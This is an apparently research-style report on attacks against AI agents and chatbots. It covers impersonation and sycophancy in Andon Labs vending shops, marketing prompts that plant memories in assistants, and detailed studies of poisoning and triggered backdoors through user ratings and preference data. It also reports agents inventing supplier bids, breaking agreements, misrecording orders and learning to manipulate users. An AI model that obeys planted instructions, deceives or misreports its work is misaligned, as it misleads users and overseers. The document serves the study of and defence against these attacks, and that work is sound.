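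Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. In one case, customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The software showed the agent only users' names, so the agent could not easily tell the impostor from the real employee. In another case, a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. Neither mistake had any effect outside the shop, because a person had to approve purchases and the email failed human review.

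The copied profile is the clearest case of an agent that could not verify what it was told. A human shopkeeper who saw only a name might also have accepted the identity, but most would still have questioned the price.

### Was the shopkeeper too eager to please?

After the first phase, Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. After the second, it suspected that the same training caused many of the remaining problems. Andon Labs described all its agents as "very sycophantic" and reported that they gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Those discounts are better evidence for Anthropic's explanation than the forged documents are, because an agent that has been told not to give discounts can refuse one without verifying anything.

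Even so, neither company compared the agent with a similar model that had not been through preference training. The shop experiments show that agents put customers' wishes ahead of their own instructions, but not how much of that behavior came from feedback.

Agents can also be too trusting of people who are not their users. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, some suppliers try to exploit the agent. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 did poorly, mainly because it trusted its environment and suppliers too much. In one case it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification. Trying to please the customer would not explain this mistake, which is closer to what Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found in question-answering tests, where models followed false claims from many sources besides the user.

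The second phase of Project Vend went better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic gave the agent newer models, customer records, a web browser and a view of what each item had cost. It also required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which it considered one of the most effective changes. Most of these changes gave the agent facts to check, or made it check them, without altering the model's training. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, although Anthropic acknowledged that its staff had begun to tire of asking for them.

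Adding a manager, Seymour, helped only partly. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic noted that the manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. In *Reality*, a Latent Space interview about their experiments, Andon Labs' founders describe how groups of agents can also drift back into behaving like helpful assistants. A second agent therefore provides little protection if the same false claim works on both.

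*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected it. Vendo also refused to obtain firearms or marijuana.

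This is encouraging, but the test differed from the newspaper trial. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson expressed relief that the agent would not supply illegal goods. If the letter was meant to authorise such goods, Vendo may have objected to them without detecting the forgery. Claudius had also refused sensitive items in 2025, while giving away ordinary ones. A fairer comparison would use a forged letter asking for free snacks, sent after weeks of messages from dozens of people. Vendo also still lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it had not.

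Newer models can also fail in the opposite direction, by being ruthless. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a year of competitive vending, simulated by Andon Labs, with a record average balance of $11,182. It also invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Training a general-purpose assistant to be helpful therefore does not inevitably make it generous when its task is to make money.

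A high profit also does not show that an agent can recognise a lie. A shopkeeper that ignored every complaint would never pay a fraudulent refund, but would also cheat every honest customer with a faulty product. Losses are just as hard to interpret, because they can come from a lack of customers rather than from fraud. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that another Claude-run Andon Labs shop had gone from $100,000 to $60,000 by September, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI. That shop had few customers of any kind.

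### Claims that affect later answers

Some false claims are meant to take effect later. If an assistant with persistent memory saves such a claim, it may use the claim weeks afterwards, when the user no longer remembers where it came from.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to manipulate AI assistants for marketing. Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. They found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all meant to make an assistant remember a company favourably, for example as a trusted source. Many of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with the company's instruction already in the request.

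The companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial services, where biased advice could do serious harm. Microsoft also found ready-made tools for adding such buttons to a website. Because these tools make an attempt so easy, companies may keep trying even if the technique rarely works.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many succeeded. For an attempt to succeed, a user has to click, the assistant has to save the note, and the note has to change a later recommendation. The researchers gave no figures for these steps. They said only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Their account of a finance chief who signs a bad contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. The count of 50 comes from email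 links alone, so it doesn't indicate how common such buttons are across the web.

Preference training probably has little to do with this problem. The company's instruction reaches the assistant as part of the user's own message, and the memory feature is meant to save preferences when users ask. Even an assistant with no sycophancy could save the same note, because the request appears to come from the user. Prompt filters and controls that let users inspect stored memories address this more directly than changing the reward would.

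However, a biased recommendation doesn't prove that someone planted a memory. An assistant that can't tell a fake shop from a real one may recommend the fake one without any stored instruction. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that AI assistants have accidentally steered shoppers to sites that scammers had made with AI.

What users say about themselves can also change later answers, even on subjects they haven't mentioned. *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), by the campaign group Global Witness, compared how Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI answered two invented people. One liked scientists, supported Covid‑19 lockdowns and trusted mainstream media, while the other disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and preferred online influencers. Neither expressed a view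 on climate change. Global Witness then asked each chatbot the same seven questions in the same order, using new accounts and a clean browser.

Grok, made by xAI, changed its answers the most. It gave the conventional persona reasonable information and recommended climate scientists and journalists. It told the conspiratorial persona that the climate crisis was uncertain and recommended people known for spreading climate misinformation, calling them "truth-tellers". It also claimed that the United Nations' food agency had projected a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030 under net-zero policies, but Global Witness could not find this projection. Grok also offered, unprompted, to make the persona's social media posts more outrageous.

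ChatGPT also adapted its answers, but it told the conspiratorial persona that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. It suggested some climate sceptics to look into, but warned that scientists disputed many of their claims. Meta AI gave both personas much the same answers. The Nerve, which also covered the test, placed ChatGPT close behind Grok. The answers Global Witness describes suggest a wider gap, because recommending someone with a warning is much less misleading than endorsing them.

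The test was small, and its design probably encouraged some of the differences. Global Witness does not report repeating the conversations, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. One question asked what the user would find most interesting about the climate conference, which invites a personalised answer. Another asked for people the user could trust, after the conspiratorial persona had said it trusted influencers. The researchers also accepted some of the chatbots' offers of further help, so the conversations were not identical.

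None of this excuses the false statements. The chatbots could not check whether the personas were real, but a real person with those beliefs would also have received a projection that Global Witness could not trace. A model can reasonably adjust the topic or tone to suit a user, but it should not change the facts, and it can keep them the same for everyone without verifying anything about the user.

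Grok's answers look like sycophancy, and training that rewarded agreement could have produced them. But such training doesn't seem to determine the outcome by itself, since ChatGPT, whose training has included user ratings, kept to the scientific consensus where Grok did not. The companies may have given their chatbots different instructions about personalisation or trained them on different data. Global Witness could not examine the instructions or the data, and xAI and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment.

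## Can ordinary users change a model for everyone by rating its answers?

Users can change small open models this way. Researchers have planted false claims and insecure coding habits just by rating a model's own answers dishonestly. The insecure code often appeared in the retrained model's ordinary answers, but the false claims rarely did. None of the experiments retrained commercial chatbots, so the risk to them is much less certain.

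The main evidence comes from *LLM Hypnosis*, a study by Hilel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first posted in July 2025 and later revised. The attacker in the study has the same access as any user, who can write prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### How a rating can plant a claim

A rating can only reward or punish something the model has written, so an attacker must first get the model to produce the false statement. Because a chatbot picks its words by probability, the same request can produce different replies, and the attacker can steer the conversation until the false statement is among the likely ones. The attacker then approves the false statement when it appears and disapproves of the ordinary answer when that appears instead.

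The variation is essential. Suppose the false answer appears with probability p. The attacker gets to approve it in a share p of attempts, and in a simple form of training each approval moves the model in proportion to 1 − p, the room left for the answer to become more likely. The average effect of an attempt is then proportional to:

p(1 − p)

The same factor appeared earlier in the formula for how training changes sycophancy. If the model almost never gives the false answer, the attacker has almost nothing to approve, and if it almost always does, approval can hardly make the answer more frequent. The main experiments used KTO, which also limits drift from the starting model, so this calculation describes them only roughly.

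It is less obvious why the false statement would appear in other people's conversations, because the ratings are equally consistent with two lessons. The model could learn only to pick a particular option in odd conversations like the attacker's, which would harm nobody, or it could learn that the statement is a good thing to write about that subject. Models don't keep separate weights for each conversation, so making a sentence more likely in one tends to make it more likely in others that use the same weights. Training usually produces a mixture of the two lessons, and only an experiment can show how much of the second a model learns.

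### Recognising a false claim and repeating it

The researchers used Zephyr‑7B‑beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the basic set-up, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which had false feedback. They tried to plant facts about an imaginary animal, false financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index, and code that skipped a standard security check on web connections.

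The first test used multiple-choice questions that offered the planted claim beside an ordinary answer. The model chose the invented fact 5% of the time before the attack and 65% afterwards. For the false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the subject. The invented facts and false news mostly did not appear. They appeared in 16% of answers only when the researchers made 5,000 of the 10,000 feedback examples false, 25 times as many as in the basic set-up.

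Much of the gap arises because a multiple-choice question only requires the model to recognise the claim and choose it over one alternative, while in an open answer the model has to produce the claim instead of anything else it might write. Going from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds of the false answer by about 35. The same multiplication would raise a statement with a probability of one in 10,000 in open answers to only about one in 300. The odds of the false news rose only about eightfold, so the invented fact's odds rose more even though its final score was lower.

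Another reason to be careful with the multiple-choice figures is that there were only two options, so a model that was merely confused about the subject would pick the false one half the time. Confusion without any false belief could therefore explain a rise from 5% to 50%, and a score of 65% is not far above that. The model's results on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, barely changed, which makes widespread confusion unlikely but doesn't rule out confusion about one imaginary animal.

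The researchers also trained the model differently for the two kinds of test. To stop it from collapsing under KTO on open-ended answers, they cut the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of examples moves the weights, to a fifth of the value used for multiple-choice, and went through the data three times instead of once. The multiple-choice figures therefore come from training at a higher learning rate, which a developer might reject if it damaged the model's writing. TinyMMLU would be a poor test for that damage because it is also multiple-choice.

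The marking scheme counted open-ended answers as poisoned fairly readily, so it did not understate the scores. GPT‑4o judged the answers, giving 70% of the weight to repetition of the planted claims and 30% to subtler signs of their influence. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4 out of 1. GPT‑4o also had to treat any claim that the imaginary animal was real as a sign of poisoning, so it could have counted answers that the model made up without the attacker's help.

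Different versions of the work report different numbers. A workshop poster by Hilel and colleagues gives open-ended success rates of 11% for the invented facts and 8% for the false news, both with large amounts of training data, and a multiple-choice rate of 86.7% for the news. In both versions, such feedback can make a model much more likely to accept a false claim presented to it, but rarely makes the model bring up the claim.

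People often ask chatbots whether something they have read is true. Such a question puts the claim in front of the model, just as a multiple-choice question does. A planted rumour could therefore do harm if the model confirms it when asked, even if the model never produces it unprompted. This is a guess, because the experiments did not test questions of that kind.

### Why insecure code spread more easily

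The retrained model produced insecure code in 60% of its open-ended answers. Insecure code was the only one of the three kinds of planted material that the model often produced without being shown it first.

The most likely reason is that the attacker was asking for a smaller change. To repeat an invented fact, the model has to write a whole statement that it would almost never have written. To write insecure code, it only has to make one different choice in an otherwise normal program, and its training data probably included programs with that same choice. A request for code that contacts a website also requires the model to make that choice, whereas an open question about an animal can be answered in many ways.

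In the first version of the study, the headline result for code came from 2,000 false ratings (40% of 5,000 examples), although the researchers wrote that a few hundred were enough to shift the model's behaviour. After training on those examples, the model preferred the insecure version of the code 53% of the time, up from 0% to 3%. The study also tested only one security flaw, so it gives little idea of how easily an attacker could plant others, particularly flaws that are rarer in the model's original training data.

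### Does the training method matter?

Most of these results depend on KTO. In the revised study, the researchers repeated their basic experiments with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single ratings. They kept the model, data and evaluation the same.

Hilel and colleagues reported effects of 11% and 5% under DPO. They call the two methods' results "comparable" and state in the abstract that the effects persist under both, so the weakness is not specific to one method. It is fair to say the effects persist if any effect counts, but "comparable" is hard to accept because 11% and 5% are far below the 65% and 81% that made the attack look serious.

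DPO's formula suggests why it might be weaker. For a pair with a false answer F marked as better than an honest answer H, training tries to increase:

log[M(F) / M₀(F)] − log[M(H) / M₀(H)]

The model in training can increase this difference by making F more likely or by making H less likely. Suppose the probability of F rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, while that of H falls from 10% to 0.1%. F is now 200 times as likely relative to H as it was before, but the model will still almost never write F.

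*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) found a similar gap. It trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but gave such answers much less often to new prompts. The paper offers the same explanation, that DPO rewards a relative preference and does not directly make the preferred answer more likely.

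DPO is vulnerable to poisoning. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked models that handle both images and text. In one test, the goal was to make them give misleading answers about whether food was healthy. With 2% of the preference pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on a small Qwen model, 87.0% on a larger one and 48.5% on InternVL3.5‑8B. The models' accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed above 95%.

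Neither 2026 study repeats the experiment with user ratings. In both, the attacker supplies finished training pairs, as a corrupt dataset provider or annotator might, and *DPOison-VL* also picks the pairs expected to have the largest effect. An ordinary user can only rate answers the chatbot writes. The contrast between the two results suggests that the attacker's control over the pairs matters at least as much as the choice of DPO, though the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

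### Users who supply only prompts

A user who never rates anything can still influence training if the developer reuses the user's prompts, as backdoor experiments by Chen and colleagues showed in 2024. With 1% of the prompts poisoned, they reported toxicity increases of 26.5% and 226.9% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The two figures reflect different ways of finding the poisoned prompts, which were either selected from existing text or optimised by a computer.

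Each percentage compares the same poisoned model's answers to prompts with and without the trigger. The results at higher poisoning rates are harder to explain.

| Share of prompts poisoned | Extra toxicity with the trigger, selected prompts | Extra toxicity with the trigger, optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.5% | 226.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 39.6% | 37.1% |
| 20% | 157.4% | 79.4% |
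| 50% | 50.4% | 56.4% |

When the share of optimised poisoned prompts rose from 1% to 50%, the measured effect fell to a quarter of its size. It should have grown if the poisoned prompts were driving it in a simple way. Part of the drop comes from measuring the effect as a percentage of a small number. At 1%, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.254 with the trigger and 0.078 without it. At 50%, the scores were 0.217 and 0.139. The score with the trigger changed little, but the score without it nearly doubled, so the percentage difference between them shrank sharply.

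The backdoor was not always well hidden. On prompts without the trigger, the original Llama 2 model scored 0.079, while most of the poisoned versions scored between 0.109 and 0.156. The researchers did not report scores for a Llama 2 model given the same training with clean prompts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase the poison caused.

The comparison with clean training covered three smaller models, and the results varied. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on everyday dialogue, the toxicity score with the trigger was 0.252 after poisoning with optimised prompts and 0.056 after clean training. In a 125-million-parameter model, the scores were 0.243 and 0.222, and poisoning with selected prompts instead produced a model that was less toxic than the clean one.

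The reward models were also much simpler than the chatbot reward models described earlier. They were ready-made classifiers that scored text for hate speech, toxicity or positive sentiment, and the attack worked by finding abuse they missed. A reward model that recognised abuse better would leave fewer prompts for the attack to use. Chen and colleagues accept this, and add that a model like ChatGPT might refuse many of the prompts, which would make the attack hard to carry out on a large scale. These doubts are in tension with their abstract, which describes a hidden compromise of models trained on users' prompts as "potentially inevitable".

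They estimated that two to ten malicious users could supply 1% of the prompts. This assumes a training set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, as in InstructGPT, and an average of about 38 prompts per user. A company that draws on a much larger pool would be harder to attack, unless it kept only a small selection that was likely to include the attackers' prompts.

### Chatbots that imitate their users

Some chatbots have learned from users more directly, by being trained to imitate what people type. Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, using two small models, one with 140 million parameters and the other Facebook's BlenderBot, with 400 million. They generated 24,000 conversations for each model, then retrained it on the users' side. Other chatbots played the users, including malicious ones meant to be abusive.

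A malicious user has more control here than in the rating experiments, because the user writes the words that the model learns to produce. Even so, when 1% of conversations contained abuse, both models gave toxic replies to fewer than 1% of polite messages. When 30% contained abuse, the smaller model gave toxic replies to 22% of polite messages and BlenderBot to 7.6%.

Hostile messages brought out the planted behaviour with much less abuse in the training conversations. With abuse in only 1% of conversations, the smaller model gave toxic replies to as many as 13.8% of toxic messages, up from 0.6% with no attack, and BlenderBot to as many as 4.7%. With abuse in 30%, the highest rates were 60.5% for the smaller model and 43.2% for BlenderBot. An abusive reply follows more naturally from an abusive message than from a friendly one, so less training was needed to produce it. This may also explain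 why insecure code spread more easily than invented facts in the experiments with ratings.

The researchers also tried to make toxic replies depend on a trigger word. When 10% of conversations contained abuse, the smaller model gave toxic replies to 74.8% of triggered messages, but BlenderBot did so for only 6.5%. When 30% contained abuse, BlenderBot's rate rose above 99%, but only if the malicious users repeated similar insults, which a developer could spot more easily.

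Weeks and colleagues suspect that BlenderBot resisted better because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. But the two models also differed in size and design, so the experiment can't establish whether the training was the reason. The experiment also left out user accounts, so it didn't test whether a company would have noticed the malicious users and blocked them.

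These chatbots are tiny by current standards, but researchers are still developing ways for models to learn from conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't require users to rate answers. It uses the user's next message, which often reveals what was wrong with the previous answer. Training moves the model towards what it would have written had it seen that message first. The method improved models trained on raw conversations with real users, and it coped well with irrelevant or messy replies.

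A method that can cope with messy replies may still be vulnerable to dishonest ones. According to the paper, the method does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial signals, and users could reward evasive or misleading answers by repeatedly responding in certain ways. As noted earlier, models often give up correct answers when a user objects. If a false objection sways the model in hindsight, this kind of training could turn a concession to one user into a change for everyone. Anyone who deploys the method should test for such an attack, which was not tested in the paper.

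### Would it work on a commercial chatbot?

An attack through ratings would have to succeed at several steps, and there is good public evidence only for the first, which is getting the chatbot to write the false statement. According to the poster by Hilel and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT‑5 produced the attacker's answer 43% of the time when given one of their prompts, compared with 68% for Zephyr‑7B and 47% for a Qwen 2.5 model. The attack needs an answer that appears sometimes but not always, so GPT‑5 is about as suitable as the open models. This is unsurprising, because a made-up sentence about an animal breaks no safety rule. But the researchers could not retrain GPT‑5 on the ratings, so the 43% figure shows only that a user would have a false answer to rate.

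The false feedback then has to reach the training data. The attacker's conversations in this study had an unusual form, so a developer that looked for it could remove many of them. Hilel and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that companies' private filters might already stop the attack. In the 2023 study, removing toxic examples before training almost completely eliminated toxic replies to polite messages, as long as the attackers didn't disguise their language. A filter for false claims would be harder to build than one for abuse, because a plausible false headline contains no offensive words to look for.

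Another obstacle, possibly the largest, is that RLHF uses the ratings to train only the reward model, whereas the researchers trained the chatbot directly on the attacker's rated answers. In RLHF, a false claim can be reinforced only if the chatbot writes it in its own answers during training, which it will seldom do if the claim is new to it.

By the formula given earlier for the effect of the KL penalty, if the reward model has learned to favour a false answer by three times λ, the odds of that answer are multiplied by about 20. An invented fact that the chatbot would otherwise write once in a million answers rises to about one in 50,000. Insecure code that it would otherwise write 3% of the time rises to about 38%. The attacker would do better if the company also trained the chatbot on the attacker's own prompts, because the chatbot would then write the false statement often enough for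 the reward model to reinforce it. None of the experiments tested this combination.

The result on insecure code is more worrying for commercial systems than the results on invented facts, because an attacker who strengthens a chatbot's occasional behavior depends much less on the rest of the training process than one who tries to introduce a new behavior. The same should apply to other existing faults, such as a tendency to recommend one brand or to accept a common myth.

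Even then, the effect depends on how much the ratings count, and at OpenAI the other reward signals might outweigh them. The number of false ratings an attacker would need also depends on how much honest feedback the company uses, which is not public. Honest ratings may not offset the false ones, because most of them will be for answers on other subjects. If the attacker picks a subject that hardly anyone asks about, there may be no honest ratings on it at all.

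A minority of users can influence a model even when nobody is trying to attack it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned to win approval by manipulating and deceiving people, and this could happen even if only 2% of the users were vulnerable and those users weren't coordinating or lying about what they liked. This weakens the argument that feedback poisoning isn't a concern because attackers would be few, although learning to exploit some users is a different failure from repeating a planted claim to all of them.

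The effect of model size is also unknown. A larger model might learn a false claim from fewer examples, or its earlier training might make it harder to change, and experiments on models with 7 billion parameters aren't enough to tell which. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA that needs less computation, and each run took less than an hour on one processor. A commercial model goes through far more training, some of it after any stage that uses ratings, and that later training could weaken a planted claim or leave it intact.

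The company might not notice a successful attack right away. The retrained model's general-knowledge scores stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on broad benchmarks would see nothing wrong. To find the planted material, someone would have to ask about the right subject or inspect the right kind of code.

Hilel and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that they had contacted major chatbot providers about the weakness, but did not mention any reply. Those providers are much better able than outside researchers to test whether the attack would work. They could add known false ratings to a copy of their feedback data, run their usual filters and training, and check whether the claims appear in the trained model's answers.

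## How much false feedback does it take?

In principle, a few dozen false comparisons could change a chatbot's answer to one question, if few people have given honest feedback on it. Suppose 20 honest comparisons favour a true answer over a false one, and an attacker adds 60 that favour the false one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those 80 comparisons alone gives the false answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward lead of ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

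The effect of this on the chatbot depends on λ, the strength of the KL penalty. With λ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(ln 3 / 0.5) = 3² = 9. A chatbot that gave the false answer 5% of the time (odds of 1 to 19) ends up giving it about 32% of the time (odds of 9 to 19).

Now add 10,000 honest ratings on other questions. The false comparisons fall from 75% of the data to 0.6%, but the result stays the same, because the fit for this question uses only the feedback on this question. If f is the number of false comparisons on the question and h the number of honest ones, then:

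final odds = starting odds × (f / h)^(1/λ)

More honest feedback on the same question greatly weakens the effect of false feedback. With 40 honest comparisons instead of 20, the false answer ends up at about 11%, and with 60 it stays at 5%.

The strength of the penalty, λ, matters just as much. An attacker facing 20 honest comparisons needs 88 false ones to make the chatbot give the false answer at least half the time when λ is 0.5, but only 27 when λ is 0.1. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the equivalent of 0.1 for most of its DPO experiments and found that a weaker penalty did make models easier to poison. Real training may stop before it reaches the exact solution, in which case the formula overstates how far the model moves.

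### What the example leaves out

A real reward model uses the same weights for every question, so honest feedback on thousands of other questions can teach it to prefer accurate answers in general, which makes it less likely to prefer the falsehood. But shared weights can also help the attacker, because false labels on other questions may push those weights in the direction the attacker wants.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) examines how an attacker who can only flip preference labels could get the same result with fewer flips. It treats the reward model as a weighted sum of features, which are numbers describing an answer, and training adjusts the weights. A flipped label then affects training only through the difference between the two answers' features. If two sets of flips have the same total effect, they produce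 the same reward model, so the attacker can use the smaller set. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, many sets have the same total effect, so the attacker is more likely to find a smaller one.

To test this, the researchers started with an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make chatbots write longer answers, then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. They trained three models on each of two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (160,800). In the table, the number of comparisons per feature is the size of the dataset divided by the number of features in the model.

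| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Increase in answer length, original attack | Increase in answer length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama‑2‑13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama‑2‑7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi‑3.5‑mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama‑2‑13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama‑2‑7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
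| HH-RLHF, Phi‑3.5‑mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving grows steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than the models had features, the researchers found no saving. That dataset comes closest to the worked example, in which feedback on one question can't replace feedback on another.

Even the largest reduction in flipped labels was modest. The attacker still had to flip about 3.5% of the labels in HH-RLHF, or roughly 5,600, and the reduction halved the effect on Phi‑3.5‑mini. The method also assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and knows a good deal about the reward model. A paid reviewer would rarely have that much information, and an ordinary user would not.

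### Why the published percentages differ

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found RLHF fairly robust to dishonest annotators. Their backdoor survived the full training process only when they poisoned about 5% of the comparisons. Other studies have since reported figures from 0.5% to 25%. The figures vary mostly because the studies differ in what the attacker wanted, what the attacker could see or change, and what the researchers counted as success.

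The amount of false feedback needed varied most within a single study. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make models trained with DPO on 42,537 comparisons give harmful answers when the prompt contained a trigger. When they chose which comparisons to poison at random, they had to poison 4% to 5% of the data, about the same as Rando and Tramèr had needed for RLHF. They then trained a copy of the model on clean data and used it to pick the comparisons likely to have the most influence. With this method, they needed to poison only 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons.

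The 0.5% figure depends on long training as well as careful selection. GPT‑4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 7B model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 3.42 with 0.5% carefully chosen poison and 3.43 with 4% random poison. After two passes, the average with 0.5% carefully chosen poison was only 2.09, barely above the 1.99 with 0.1% random poison.

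An attacker would also struggle to choose the right examples without access to the model. The most influential examples for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared more of theirs, but still only 22% of the top 0.5%.

Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to falsify about 25% of the data, or more than 10,000 comparisons, even when they chose the examples carefully. The worked example suggests why a trigger lowers that number. Honest reviewers don't use the attacker's trigger, so none of their comparisons directly contradict the false ones that contain it. To get harmful answers to ordinary prompts, an attacker has to outweigh all the honest comparisons in which reviewers preferred a safe answer.

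This also shows that the worked example is wrong to assume models learn each kind of prompt separately. A prompt with a trigger looks much like the same prompt without one, so the model applies what it has learned about harmful requests to both until enough poisoned examples teach it to treat the trigger as an exception. If models did learn them separately, a handful of comparisons with the trigger would be enough, because there would be no honest feedback to offset them.

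Some attackers can write the answers as well as label them. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds comparisons to a public dataset to make a chatbot praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons (1%) to a set of 349,000, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a set of 44,000. They then trained an 11-billion-parameter model in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt and learned from the one the reward model scored highest.

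The attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. An attack counted as successful if mentions of the target in the intended tone became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers. On the smaller dataset, all six attempts at praise led the model to praise the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the target had nothing to do with the question. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five cases the model criticised the target in no more than 3% of its answers.

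The headline figure of 1% excludes the attacker's answers that Baumgärtner and colleagues also added to the examples for supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 5.1% of the data for the larger dataset and 2.3% for the smaller one. These examples gave the later training a behavior to strengthen. Every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in the attacker's intended tone more than 5.3% of the time. When the researchers ranked the poisoned models' answers with a clean reward model, answers with the planted mentions seldom came first until most of the answers contained them.

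A high percentage can also reflect a mild effect. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset to make a model's answers longer. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than a cleanly trained model on 73% of prompts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were equally wordy. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (short pieces of text).

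The researchers used the whole dataset to choose which labels to flip, and choosing carefully helped. When they instead flipped labels at random among comparisons in which the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers on only 57% of prompts. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, careful choice had no clear advantage over random flipping.

The same 5% rate had a much larger effect when Wang and colleagues chose labels to favour exclamation marks. Their measure of how often these appeared in answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. As with the insecure code in the experiments with user ratings, the change to each answer was small, since a model can add an exclamation mark to almost any answer.

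| Study | Attacker's goal | What the attacker could do | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Harmful answers after a trigger | Write prompts and choose labels | About 5% | The backdoor survived RLHF |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | Harmful answers after a trigger | Add triggers and flip labels, guided by a clean copy of the model | 0.5% | About as harmful as 4% random poison after five passes |
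| Pathmanathan and colleagues, without a trigger | Harmful answers to ordinary prompts | Flip labels, guided by a clean copy of the model | About 25% | About the same effect as 50% random poison |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Praise or criticism of a target | Add whole comparisons and fine-tuning examples | 1% or 4.6% of comparisons, plus 5.1% or 2.3% of fine-tuning examples | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
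| Wang and colleagues | Longer answers | Flip labels after seeing the whole dataset | 5% | Longer answers than the clean model on 73% of prompts |

*PoisonBench*, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by running the same attacks on many models. It found that an attack's effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the share of poisoned data, and that larger models were not reliably harder to poison. If that pattern holds generally, there is no threshold below which poison stops working, and a figure such as 5% is only the point at which researchers decided the effect was large enough to count.

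### Poison at more than one stage

Most of these studies examine what an attacker could achieve with a single dataset. When training has several stages, a later stage can remove or restore what an attacker planted in an earlier one.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities with a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. They first poisoned supervised fine-tuning. Changing 90 of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse (2%) made it comply with more than 90% of such requests. Clean preference training, with either DPO or RLHF, then brought the rate close to zero.

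The backdoor had become inactive but was not entirely gone from the model. In the DPO experiments, poisoning a small amount of the preference data was enough to reactivate it.

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Comparisons poisoned in DPO | Compliance with harmful requests containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
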